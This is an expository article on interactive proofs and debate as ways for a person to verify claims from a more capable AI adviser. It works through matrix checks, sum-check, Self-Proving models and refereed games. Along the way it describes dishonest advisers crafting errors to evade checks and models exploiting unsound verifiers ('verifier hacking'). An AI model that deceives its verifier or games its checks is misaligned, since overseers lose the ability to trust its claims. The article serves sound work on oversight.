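# Theoretical limits on verifying a more knowledgeable AI adviser by questioning it

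## The adviser, the verifier and what counts as a guarantee

In verification by questioning, a person must decide whether to accept a claim from someone who knows more about the matter, and can only ask questions and look at the answers. Computer scientists have studied this problem since 1985 as interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. Researchers in AI safety have taken up the theory because AI systems now give users derivations, plans and audits that the users could not have written and often cannot read in full. Its theorems describe what such a user can establish and how much work that takes, but they rest on assumptions, and it is often unclear whether real AI systems and people meet them.

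*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a language model that draws up a conference timetable and claims it has no conflicts. This means that, according to the records, the speakers and the room are free whenever a session needs them, and that sessions whose times overlap have neither a speaker nor a room in common. With ten sessions, there are 100 separate requirements, one for each session and two for each pair of sessions. With 300 sessions, there are 90,000, and the organiser could neither build the timetable by hand nor check it in full. She can still ask about one requirement at a time. Lee is both giving a keynote and sitting on a panel, so the organiser asks whether Lee can attend both. If the keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:15, comparing those two entries disproves the claim. If the times don't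 overlap, she learns very little about the other requirements.

The *adviser*, called the "prover" in the theory, is the language model in this example. The *verifier* is the organiser, though a simple program that uses little compute could take her place. A *query* is a message from the verifier to which the adviser must reply, and each query may depend on earlier replies. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

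A verifier restricted to queries gives up several checks that people rely on in practice. She cannot run the plan to see whether it works, or wait for the day of the conference, when any conflict would appear too late to be of use. She also cannot inspect the model's weights and activations for signs that the adviser believes something other than what it tells her. Losing this last check matters because Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method whose feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training. Their theorem concerns training, so it does not rule out checking the claims of an existing adviser, but it is a good reason to want guarantees that hold for dishonest advisers as well as honest ones.

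### Completeness and soundness

Interactive proofs have two such guarantees, and *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) states them in a form that suits language models. Let x be a question with exactly one correct answer.

- *Completeness*: there is an honest prover that, for every x, gets the verifier to accept the correct answer. Amit and colleagues require this to happen with probability 1; other versions settle for a high probability.
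- *Soundness*: for every prover, every x and every incorrect answer y, the verifier accepts y with probability at most s. The number s is the soundness error.

Each condition is trivial to satisfy alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Completeness requires only that one good prover exist, but soundness must hold against every prover, including those with unlimited computing power that know exactly how the verifier works. The verifier protects herself by choosing some of her queries with coin tosses whose results the prover cannot predict.

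For the advice to be useful, the verifier must also have less computing power than the honest prover. Amit and colleagues observe that she could otherwise do the computation herself and would not need advice. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) makes the condition stricter by requiring that checking take less computation than any known way of computing the answer.

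### Freivalds' check

It may seem doubtful that anyone could check an answer for much less than the cost of finding it, without trusting whoever supplied it. The standard example is a test of matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. An adviser receives two square tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a third table C, claiming that C is the product AB. The schoolbook way of computing AB takes about n³ multiplications. The verifier does this instead:

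1. She draws a random vector t, a column of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. She multiplies B by t, and then multiplies A by the result, which gives ABt without her ever computing AB.
3. She multiplies C by t and compares. If the two columns differ anywhere, she rejects.

A correct C always passes, and an incorrect C passes with probability at most 1/2. To prove the bound, let D = AB − C and suppose C is wrong. Then D has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. Suppose the verifier has drawn every entry of t except the k-th. If the last draw is 0, the j-th entry of Dt is a sum fixed by the other draws. If it is 1, the nonzero entry of D is added to that sum. The two possible totals differ, so at most one is zero, and at least one of the two equally likely draws exposes the error.

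Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). An adviser who returns 13 instead of 12 passes when the second entry of t is 0 and fails when it is 1, so the chance of passing equals the bound of one half.

One round is weak evidence, but the verifier can repeat it with fresh vectors. A wrong product passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. For tables of 1,000 rows, each round takes at most about three million multiplications, so 20 rounds take at most about 60 million, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method of computing the product. Faster ways to multiply matrices exist, but none is known to run in the order of n² steps that the check needs, so the check's advantage grows with the size of the tables.

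The bound is the same whether the errors in C are honest mistakes or the adviser designed them to be as hard to detect as possible. But the adviser must hand over C before the verifier draws t, since an adviser that knew t in advance could put its errors in the columns of C that t multiplies by zero. The bound also requires the verifier to do her arithmetic correctly, which is safer to assume of a program than of a person.

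Freivalds' check is an unusual form of questioning because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the verifier works from a fixed submitted result and asks nothing once she has C. Harder problems usually have no such shortcut, so the verifier has to check the answer through conversation rather than simple algebra.

### Refutation, certificate and finding nothing wrong

If ABt and Ct differ for some vector t, the verifier has a *refutation*. The claim is false, and she can show t to anyone who doubts it. If 20 fresh vectors all pass, she has a *certificate*, because a false claim would have had less than one chance in a million of passing all of them. This is weaker than a logical proof, but she knows a bound on the probability of error and can lower it by running more rounds.

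Much of what people call questioning ends in neither. The organiser asks about whatever looks odd, the adviser gives a sensible reply each time, and eventually she runs out of time or ideas. She has *failed to find anything wrong*, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely her questions were to expose an error if there was one. Suppose a ten-session timetable has 100 requirements, exactly one of which fails, and she checks 20 drawn at random, with repeats allowed. She will miss the failure about 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if she carries out nine checks in ten correctly, she needs 332 random draws to reduce the chance of accepting a bad timetable to 5%. If she made no mistakes in checking, she could find out for certain by checking all 100 requirements once, so sampling saves her no work.

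The matrix check does so much better because each entry of Ct adds up roughly half of an entire row of C, so a random vector t catches a single wrong entry half the time. A verifier who instead recomputed one randomly chosen entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 product would find that error with probability one in a million. When a single error affects the answers to only a few of the possible questions, as in the timetable, a few random questions can only rule out claims that are wrong in many places.

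When the questions have no known chance of catching an error, an answer that survives them may be no more likely to be correct. Zhang and colleagues had one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenge the answers of a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. Haiku accepted 25% of the correct initial answers unchanged and 32% of the incorrect ones. For the same pair on GPQA Diamond, an easier test, the figures were 67% and 15%. Haiku had no prescribed checks to run on either test, so the results are not evidence against any theorem. They do suggest that surviving free-form challenge is the weakest evidence of correctness on the hardest questions, where a user would most want to rely on it.

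In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, the verifier also rejects a claim when she runs out of rounds, so a rejected claim may well be true.

### Guarantees about a claim and about an adviser

Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. That score does not guarantee that 42 is correct, because it is an average over many questions and Bob's may be among the 10% that the model gets wrong.

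Soundness, by contrast, is a *claim guarantee*, meaning that for each false claim, it bounds the chance that the verifier accepts it. A benchmark score is an *adviser guarantee*, which bounds how often the adviser is wrong over some set of questions. A claim guarantee can yield an adviser guarantee. If a model gets its answers past a sound verifier 95% of the time on some distribution of questions, and the soundness error is 1%, then the model is right at least 94% of the time on that distribution. Bob's case shows that an adviser guarantee does not yield a claim guarantee.

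Interaction can also reduce the work needed for adviser guarantees. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider an auditor who wants to confirm a model's claimed accuracy to within some gap g. In the simplest version, the auditor picks on the order of 1/g² test inputs, and the model's owner reports whether the model got each one right. The auditor compares the average with the claim, then re-marks a random sample of the outputs herself, with a sample size on the order of 1/g. An owner who shifts the average by g has to lie about at least a fraction g of the inputs, so a sample of that size will probably include a lie. For a gap of one percentage point, and ignoring constant factors, the owner marks about 10,000 outputs and the auditor about 100. If the inputs come from the real world, the auditor still has to collect all 10,000,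 and Couteau and colleagues prove that in general interaction cannot reduce that number. The result tells her something about the model's average accuracy but does not help Bob.

Claim guarantees are often misread. A soundness error of 5% means that a false claim is accepted with probability at most 5%, not that 95% of accepted claims are true. Suppose that an adviser makes 10,000 claims, of which only 100 are true, and that the verifier accepts all the true ones. On average, up to 495 of the 9,900 false claims may also be accepted, in which case about five in six accepted claims are false. If the adviser may make a new claim after every rejection, and each false claim has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, it has about an even chance of getting one accepted within 14 attempts. Both problems become much smaller when the soundness error is one in a million, which is one reason to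 care whether a protocol lets the verifier reduce the error with little extra work.

### Oracles and the sizes of problems

Some computation could settle every claim discussed so far, but many claims that people want advice on can't be settled this way. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract drafted by a language model. Each passage is correct if a competent human judges it so, but having a human read the entire contract costs too much. They model the human as an *oracle*, a source of answers that the parties can consult but whose workings they cannot inspect. An external database such as the web can also be an oracle. The aim is a verifier who consults the oracle far less often than she would need to if she did the whole job herself.

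A theorem about interactive proofs *relativises* if it remains true when every party may consult the same arbitrary oracle. This condition is demanding because it rules out exploiting any structure in the oracle's answers. Freivalds' check adds up entries of a table, but there is no comparable operation for a lawyer's opinions of 400 clauses.

Theorists describe the reach of a protocol by the class of problems for which it works. Four classes matter here:

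- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the size of the input, such as checking whether a given table is the product of two others.
- **NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" has a reasonably short proof that a computer can check in that sort of time, such as whether a conflict-free timetable exists for a given set of sessions, where the timetable itself is the proof.
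- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.
- **NEXP** is like NP except that the proof, and the time to check it, may be exponentially long, as with the question whether three colours suffice to colour a network with no link between two nodes of the same colour, when the network is so vast that only a short program describes it.

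Each class contains the ones before it. Most theorists believe that all four differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE. For an adviser and a verifier, the interesting problems are beyond NP, where a true claim may have no short written proof. A single prover can still convince a verifier of any true claim in PSPACE by answering questions, a theorem usually written IP = PSPACE. Chen and colleagues note that this theorem does not relativise, whereas the corresponding theorem for two opposed provers does.

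Much of the disagreement about what questioning can achieve comes from that difference. On the most optimistic view, a verifier who chooses questions well can force a single adviser to prove its claims, even some that depend on human judgment. Advocates of debate reply that for claims that depend on human judgment, the verifier needs two advisers with opposed interests, so that each has a reason to point out the other's errors. Sceptics hold that questioning tests only whether an adviser's answers are consistent with each other, so the verifier can't detect a false but coherent story without knowing some of the facts independently.

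## The case that one adviser can be made to prove its claims

A few hundred random checks will usually miss a single conflict in a timetable with 90,000 requirements. The case for relying on one adviser starts with a way to make such errors easier to find. If the verifier can express a claim in terms of polynomials, a single error changes the answers to nearly all the questions she might ask, so a random question is likely to expose it, even if the adviser has unlimited computing power.

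### The sum-check protocol

*Algebraic methods for interactive proof systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced the technique behind the sum-check protocol. The protocol lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1, without adding up the terms herself.

An example is the polynomial g(a, b, c) = 2a³ + ac + bc. Its values at the eight 0/1 settings of a, b and c add up to 12. The parties do all their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 100 + 5 equals 4. The value of g is at most 4 at each setting, so the total is at most 32 and its remainder identifies it.

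An honest adviser states the total, 12, and the protocol goes as follows:

1. The adviser leaves a as an unknown X, adds up g over the four settings of b and c, and sends the resulting polynomial. The term 2a³ appears in all four settings, ac contributes X in the two where c = 1, and bc contributes 1 in the one where b = c = 1. The message is therefore 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier checks that its degree is at most 3 and that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 11, add up to 12. She then draws a random number r₁ from 0 to 100 and sends it to the adviser.
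2. The adviser sets a = r₁, leaves b as the unknown and adds up over c. The verifier checks that the new polynomial has degree at most 1 and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the value of the previous polynomial at r₁. She draws r₂ and sends it.
3. The adviser sets b = r₂ and leaves c as the unknown. The verifier makes the same two checks against the previous polynomial at r₂, and draws r₃.
4. The verifier computes g(r₁, r₂, r₃) herself. She accepts if it equals the value of the last polynomial at r₃.

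Now suppose the adviser claims that the total is 14. It can't send the honest polynomial, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. Its best choice is a polynomial that passes the check and agrees with the honest one at as many points as possible. One such choice is 9X³ − 5X² + 8X + 1, which takes the values 1 and 13 at 0 and 1, and agrees with the honest polynomial at 0, 2 and 3. If the verifier draws one of those three numbers, everything the adviser has to defend from then on is true, and it can finish the conversation honestly.

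Suppose that she draws 4, and later 10 and 7:

| Round | Adviser's polynomial | Honest polynomial | Draw | Adviser's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9X³ − 5X² + 8X + 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 4 | 24 | 16 |
| 2 | 9X + 58 | X + 58 | 10 | 47 | 68 |
| 3 | 94X + 27 | 14X + 27 | 7 | 79 | 24 |

Each of the adviser's polynomials passes the check against the previous one only by committing the adviser to another false value. After round 1, the adviser has to defend a sum of 24 when the true sum is 16, and after round 2, a sum of 47 when the true sum is 68. At the end, it has to defend a single value, the claim that g(4, 10, 7) is 79. The verifier computes g(4, 10, 7), gets 24, and rejects.

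The error bound uses the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d roots, which Katz gives as a preliminary in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*. If the adviser's first polynomial differs from the honest one, their difference has degree at most 3, so they agree at no more than 3 of the 101 possible draws. In rounds 2 and 3 the degree is at most 1, so at most one draw in each round lets the adviser escape detection. Its total chance of escaping is therefore at most 3/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 5/101, or about 5%. An adviser using the best possible strategy escapes 4.88% of the time, so the bound is almost exact. More computing power would not help it, because two different cubics cannot agree at more than three points.

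A larger prime makes the error bound far smaller. Replacing 101 with 2⁶¹ − 1 lowers it below one in 10¹⁷, while the numbers in the messages become only about nine times as long.

With three variables she could easily have added up the eight terms, but the number of terms doubles with each extra variable. With 60 variables there are more than 10¹⁸ terms, whereas the protocol takes 60 rounds of short messages and one evaluation of g.

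She must draw from all 101 numbers, even though the claim concerns only 0 and 1. If she drew only 0 or 1, the adviser could put the whole error into one of the two values in each round and have an even chance of escaping each time. She would catch it with probability 1/8 in the example, and less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts with 60 variables, which is no better than checking one term of the sum at random. Drawing from all 101 numbers works because a low-degree polynomial that is wrong at 0 or 1 is also wrong almost everywhere else, so she can detect a single false term from nearly any point.

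### From logical formulas to IP = PSPACE

Many of the claims people care about can be turned into sums of polynomials, although most don't start out in that form. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The formula "(x or y) and not z" becomes (1 − (1 − x)(1 − y))(1 − z), which equals 1 at the settings that make the formula true and 0 at the other 0/1 settings. Its sum over all eight settings of x, y and z is 3, the number of ways to make the formula true. The polynomial can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as x = 57. Those values have no logical meaning, but the sum-check protocol needs them.

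An adviser can therefore prove that a formula has no solution by proving that the count of solutions is zero. For a formula with 60 variables, the parties need a prime above 2⁶⁰, so that a positive count can't leave a remainder of zero. If a formula has a solution, the solution itself is a short proof of that, but nobody knows how to give a short written proof that a formula has no solution, for formulas in general.

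According to Lowd's lecture notes, the work of Lund and colleagues implies that one adviser can prove the answer to any problem of counting solutions of this kind, and to any problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy consists of questions with a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every".

*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) removed the limit on alternations. For example, a player can force a win in Hex if there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on to the end of the game. "For every y" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "there is a y" combines the two values with the rule for "or". Each of these steps can double the degree in the remaining variables, so after 100 of them a message could have around 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. A proof of the theorem has to keep bringing the degree back down. One way is to replace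 high powers of x with x itself, since they are equal when x is 0 or 1, and to add rounds that check the adviser has done so correctly.

PSPACE is also the upper limit on what a single adviser can prove. Boston University's *Lecture Notes 22* sketch the reason. A computer with a reasonable amount of memory can work through every possible conversation and find the highest probability that any adviser could get a claim accepted. Given enough time, it could therefore settle the claim without an adviser. Several advisers who cannot communicate with each other can enable a verifier to check claims beyond this limit.

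The Boston notes also show how unexpected the result was. In 1987 Fortnow and Sipser had constructed an oracle relative to which a single prover cannot prove even some claims that no solution exists. It therefore seemed that interactive proofs might be little stronger than written ones, and showing otherwise would require a technique that failed in the presence of oracles. Lund and colleagues announced such a technique on 13 December 1989, and Shamir announced his theorem on 26 December.

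The theorem needs both interaction and randomness. If the verifier used no randomness, the adviser could predict all her questions and write out the whole conversation in advance for her to check. Questioning could then verify no more than a written proof can, which limits it to NP. As in Freivalds' check, the adviser must also commit to each answer before it learns the next random draw. Otherwise, an adviser falsely claiming 14 could send a first polynomial that agrees with the honest one at r₁ and pass every later check.

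The adviser could instead write down a reply for every possible draw. In the small example that would take 1 + 101 + 101² = 10,303 polynomials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With interaction, the adviser has to write only a small fraction of them. According to lecture notes from MIT, researchers don't believe that every long computation has a much shorter written proof, and interactive proofs are a way around that limit.

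The verifier's questions in sum-check are just random numbers, so she doesn't have to outwit the adviser or guess where it has hidden an error. She can even let it see each coin toss once it has committed to its answer. This may be the theory's most encouraging feature for someone who knows much less than her adviser.

### Honest advisers with limited computing power

In the theorem IP = PSPACE, the honest prover has unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. With 60 variables, an honest adviser may have to add up 10¹⁸ terms before sending its first message. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum point out in *Delegating Computation* (2008) that the honest prover in earlier protocols needs more than polynomial time even when the original problem is easy.

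Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a protocol for a client who hands a feasible computation to a stronger machine and must decide whether to believe the result. One of their examples is BOINC, a platform on which volunteers lend their computers to scientific projects. Its recommended safeguard was to give each task to several volunteers and assume that most answer correctly. Their protocol replaces that assumption with a proof from a single volunteer.

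Their theorem describes a computation as a circuit with S gates arranged in d layers, where each layer uses the results of earlier ones. For an input of length n:

- the honest prover's running time is polynomial in S;
- the verifier's running time is about n + d, multiplied by a power of the logarithm of S;
- the messages have a total length of about d, multiplied by a similar factor;
- the honest prover always succeeds, and no prover, however powerful, gets a false result accepted with probability above 1/2 in one run.

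The protocol works backwards through the circuit. The adviser states the output, and a run of sum-check reduces that claim to one about the value, at a random point, of the polynomial that encodes the layer before it. Further runs repeat this layer by layer until the claim concerns only the input, which the verifier has, so she can check it herself.

Researchers call such proofs *doubly efficient*, because both the verifier and the honest prover are efficient. How much work the verifier saves depends on the depth d, the number of steps that must happen in sequence. If a computation has a billion gates arranged in 100 layers, her work grows with the input length and the number of layers, apart from logarithmic factors. If it has a billion steps that each depend on the one before, this theorem saves her no work. Amit and colleagues describe a later result, from 2016, that needs only a constant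 number of rounds and covers every polynomial-time computation that uses much less memory than the length of its input.

Amit and colleagues also report that the honest prover's work can be roughly proportional to the size of the circuit, so proving a result need not take much more work than computing it. The overhead still matters in practice. In *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving*, Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) call sum-check a foundation of modern cryptographic proof systems and identify the prover's work as a bottleneck. But this is an engineering problem, and the extra work falls on the party with more computing power.

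### Self-Proving Models

An honest prover exists in theory for all these problems, but that doesn't mean anyone can train a language model to be one. As Amit and colleagues note, completeness does not guarantee that the verifier will accept a prover that is almost honest. A model might have the right answer but make one mistake in the proof, and the verifier would have to reject the proof.

A *Self-Proving model* is one that, on questions drawn from a stated distribution, usually gives an answer and convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. A badly trained model can waste time on failed proofs, but it can't weaken the verifier's protection against false answers.

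Amit and colleagues tested the idea by training a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two integers of up to 10,000 (the largest number that divides both) and to prove its answer. Paradise (2026), a member of the team, gives the example of 92 and 78 in the lecture *Self-Proving Models*. The model answers 2 and supplies the numbers −11 and 13 as proof. The verifier checks that 2 divides both integers and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any common divisor of 92 and 78 must also divide that sum, so none can be larger than 2, and for the same reason a false answer never passes the check.

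The team compared several ways of training the model. In *Transcript Learning*, it learns from records of an honest prover convincing the verifier. In *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF), it generates its own answers and proofs, and the training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. RLVF has to start from a model that already succeeds some of the time, or there is nothing to reinforce. In the annotated version of Transcript Learning, the records also include intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method of finding the divisor and the two numbers in the proof. On 1,000 pairs of integers that the models had not seen in training, the results were:

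| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no proofs |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected about 40% of the model's answers. Nearly all of those answers were correct but had faulty proofs, so learning to prove was much harder than learning to answer. Annotating the training transcripts with intermediate steps eliminated most of these failures, and the models could also prove answers that needed more steps of Euclid's algorithm than the annotations included. RLVF helped too, but it took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for Transcript Learning.

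This is good evidence that a model can learn to prove its answers, but it is a very easy case. The verifier asks no questions, because the two numbers are a complete written proof, and she could run Euclid's algorithm herself with little computation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can learn a protocol like sum-check, in which it has to answer unpredictable questions over many rounds. Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning converges to a Self-Proving model, but their proof relies on a convexity assumption, which they acknowledge does not hold for neural networks in general. Their methods also require a separate model for each kind of problem. Paradise lists as an open question whether a single model can satisfy many verifiers.

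The training method is now widely used, but usually without the guarantee. In November 2024 Lambert and colleagues used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train Tülu 3, a family of language models. Amit and colleagues regard RLVR as an implementation of RLVF, and other groups have since applied RLVR to medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics. But Paradise concedes that the verifiers in this work "have rarely been provably sound". A program that rewards a model for passing a set of tests can greatly improve the model and still accept wrong answers that happen to pass. Paradise names "verifier hacking" as one possible result of giving up worst-case soundness. The success of RLVR shows that feedback from automatic checkers is useful in training, but not that users can rely on an answer because a checker accepted it.

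Other researchers train the verifier as well, which could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody has written a checker. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts this with Self-Proving Models, whose verifiers are hand-written. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines a prover as *checkable* if some verifier accepts all its correct answers and no adversarial proof can get an incorrect answer past that verifier. If the verifier is a short program, a person can prove the second condition by analysing the code, but for a trained network, researchers can usually say only that they have failed to find a proof that fools it. Game theory offers limited help. According to Paradise, in the simplest games of this kind an equilibrium is guaranteed to be complete and sound only if the verifier fixes its strategy first, and training may not reach an equilibrium.

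### What the verifier must already have

To use sum-check, the verifier needs a precise description of the claim and the ability to evaluate one polynomial at a random point. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* includes access to the polynomial in its set-up. In the example, the verifier knew the formula for g, so she could compute g(4, 10, 7). Without that last step, she would have had no reason to reject, because the adviser's three false polynomials were consistent with each other.

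For a logical formula, the evaluation takes about as much work as reading the formula and doing the arithmetic. In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier needs the whole input and a short description of the circuit, because she doesn't have time to read a circuit with a billion gates.

The conference timetable meets both conditions. The number of failed requirements is a sum over sessions and pairs of sessions, and the adviser claims that this sum is zero. A program with the timetable and the availability records could check the claim with this kind of protocol and would very probably catch even a single conflict. For 300 sessions, having the program test all 90,000 requirements would be simpler, but for a much larger schedule the protocol would save work. The protocol would still prove only that the timetable fits the records. If the records had Lee's availability wrong,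 an honest adviser could prove that there were no conflicts and Lee would still miss the panel.

It also matters which claim the adviser proves. *Neural Interactive Proofs* mentions "proofs of inference", which certify that an answer is what a given model outputs for a given question. Such a proof would protect a customer whose supplier had secretly substituted a cheaper model. It wouldn't show whether the answer was true, because a model can run correctly and still output a false answer.

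These requirements are reasonable for algebra, scheduling, software with an exact specification and mathematics in a formal language, where the case for a single adviser is very strong. They are much harder to meet for the legal contract that Chen and colleagues discuss, and they note that the classical theorems assume a computation with a mathematical definition. A lawyer can judge whether a clause is enforceable, but she can't make that judgment when the protocol assigns the statement "this clause is enforceable" the value 57 instead of true or false.

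## The case for questioning two opposed advisers

Advocates of debate would have the lawyer judge only questions she can normally answer, such as whether clause 212 is enforceable. She then needs to know which clause to check. If one clause in 400 is bad, checking one at random has a 1 in 400 chance of finding it. A second adviser that has read the contract and gains by exposing the first can tell her which clause it is.

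Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate between two AI systems as a way to train them on tasks that people can't judge unaided. Both systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one system gains what the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if so, each system will do best by telling the truth.

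"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either answer is a large tree of objections and replies, but the judge hears only one path through it. She can rely on that path if both sides argue well, because each will have chosen the point most damaging to the other.

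### Finding one wrong step in a million

The method is easiest to see in a computation. Suppose a bank's program applies 1,048,576 (2²⁰) transactions to an account in order. It rejects any payment larger than the balance, so each step depends on the ones before it. The adviser claims the closing balance is £4,310, and its opponent claims £4,460. The verifier can apply a single transaction by hand, but there are too many to apply them all.

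She asks both of them for the balance halfway through. If their answers differ, the dispute started in the first half, and if they match, it started in the second. She keeps that half, asks about its midpoint, and carries on in the same way. Suppose the two agree on every balance up to transaction 699,999 and disagree from then on:

| Question | Balance after transaction | Answers | Where the dispute starts |
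|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | same | 524,289 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | different | 524,289 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | same | 655,361 to 786,432 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | 699,998 | same | 699,999 to 700,000 |
| 20 | 699,999 | same | 700,000 |

After 20 questions, a single transaction remains. Both sides agree that the balance before it was £120, and the bank's records show a payment of £150. The adviser claims the account went to −£30, while the opponent claims the payment bounced. The verifier applies the rule and decides in the opponent's favour.

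An honest party can't lose this game. Every balance it reports is correct, so any balance on which the two parties agree is also correct, and when the verifier calculates the next one herself, her result must match the honest party's. She uses no randomness, so there is no probability of error to reduce. A computation of a billion steps would take only ten more questions. The single-adviser protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum saves the verifier no work here, because each step depends on the one before.

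However, the verifier has shown only that the adviser made an error. She can conclude that the closing balance is £4,460 only if she assumes that at least one of the two advisers was honest throughout.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, developed this approach under that assumption for a client who sends a computation to several cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), covers any efficiently computable function, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. A real program's memory is too large to send at every question, so a server can instead send a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the memory's contents. The guarantee then also requires that no server can find two different contents with the same fingerprint. The team built a prototype called Quin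 for Windows programs and ran it on live cloud servers.

The method also works with more than two parties. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the referee repeats the search until all remaining parties agree on the result. Each search eliminates at least one party, so a single honest party can defeat any number of dishonest ones, although its work grows with their number. *Dave* (2024) also settles disputes between competing claims by finding the first state on which they differ and checking one step. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) reports that one refereed delegation protocol is in commercial use, in an application where the competing parties act strategically. It adds that the known protocols suit fully specified, deterministic computations whose inputs the verifier can read in full.

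### A game on a quantified formula

Debate can also settle questions for which there is no feasible computation to run. Irving and colleagues show this by starting with a judge working alone and adding turns. A judge with limited time can settle problems in P on her own, and problems in NP if an adviser gives her a proof to check. If an opponent can then reply once, she can settle claims of the form "there is an x such that for every y, this condition holds". The adviser chooses x, and the opponent looks for a y that breaks the condition. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the claims she can settle.

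One example is the claim that there is an x such that for every y there is a z for which "(x or y) and (z differs from y)" is true, where each variable is 0 or 1. The adviser chooses x, the opponent chooses y, and then the adviser chooses z. If the adviser starts with x = 1, it can always win by making z the opposite of y. If it starts with x = 0, the opponent can win by choosing y = 0, which makes "x or y" false. The adviser has a winning strategy exactly when the claim is true, so this claim is true.

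One hundred variables have more than 10³⁰ possible settings, but one play of the game produces only one of them, so the verifier evaluates the condition once. Every problem in PSPACE can be put in this form, with a number of turns that grows only as a power of the size of the question. The game can't solve problems outside PSPACE, for the same reason that a single adviser can't. Together, these two results give the theorem DEBATE = PSPACE. Irving and colleagues call such results only analogies and don't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

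### Why the game survives an oracle

A single adviser can also prove any true claim in PSPACE, so if every claim were a formula, adding an opponent would not let the verifier establish anything more. The opponent makes a difference when a claim depends on an oracle, such as a lawyer's opinions.

Consider again the adviser that claimed a total of 14 for the polynomial g(a, b, c) = 2a³ + ac + bc, when its values at the eight 0/1 settings add up to 12. With an opponent present, the verifier can do without sum-check:

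1. She asks the adviser to split its total between the settings with a = 0 and those with a = 1. The true subtotals are 1 and 11. The adviser has to reach 14, so it claims 1 and 13, and the opponent points to the 13.
2. The adviser splits 13 into 5 for b = 0 and 8 for b = 1. The true figures are 5 and 6, and the opponent points to the 8.
3. The adviser splits 8 into 2 for c = 0 and 6 for c = 1. The opponent points to the 6.
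4. The verifier computes g(1, 1, 1), gets 4, and rejects.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below some limit, and the verifier has to test only one number for primality. With two opposed advisers, she evaluates g at one of the eight settings that the claim was about, whereas in sum-check she had to evaluate it at (4, 10, 7), a point that has no meaning in the original claim.

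That is why the lawyer can take part. If the adviser claims that a contract has no unenforceable clauses, the last question in the debate is whether one particular clause is enforceable. The game on a quantified formula likewise ends with checking whether the condition holds at the one setting the players reach. The proof of DEBATE = PSPACE assumes only that the verifier can evaluate the condition at that setting, so the condition may include calls to any oracle.

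The single-adviser proof needs values in between the lawyer's yes-or-no answers. A polynomial matches all of those answers, but computing its value at a random point would generally require every one of them, which is the work the verifier is trying to avoid. A cleverer single-adviser protocol cannot solve this problem for every oracle, because Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle for which no such protocol works.

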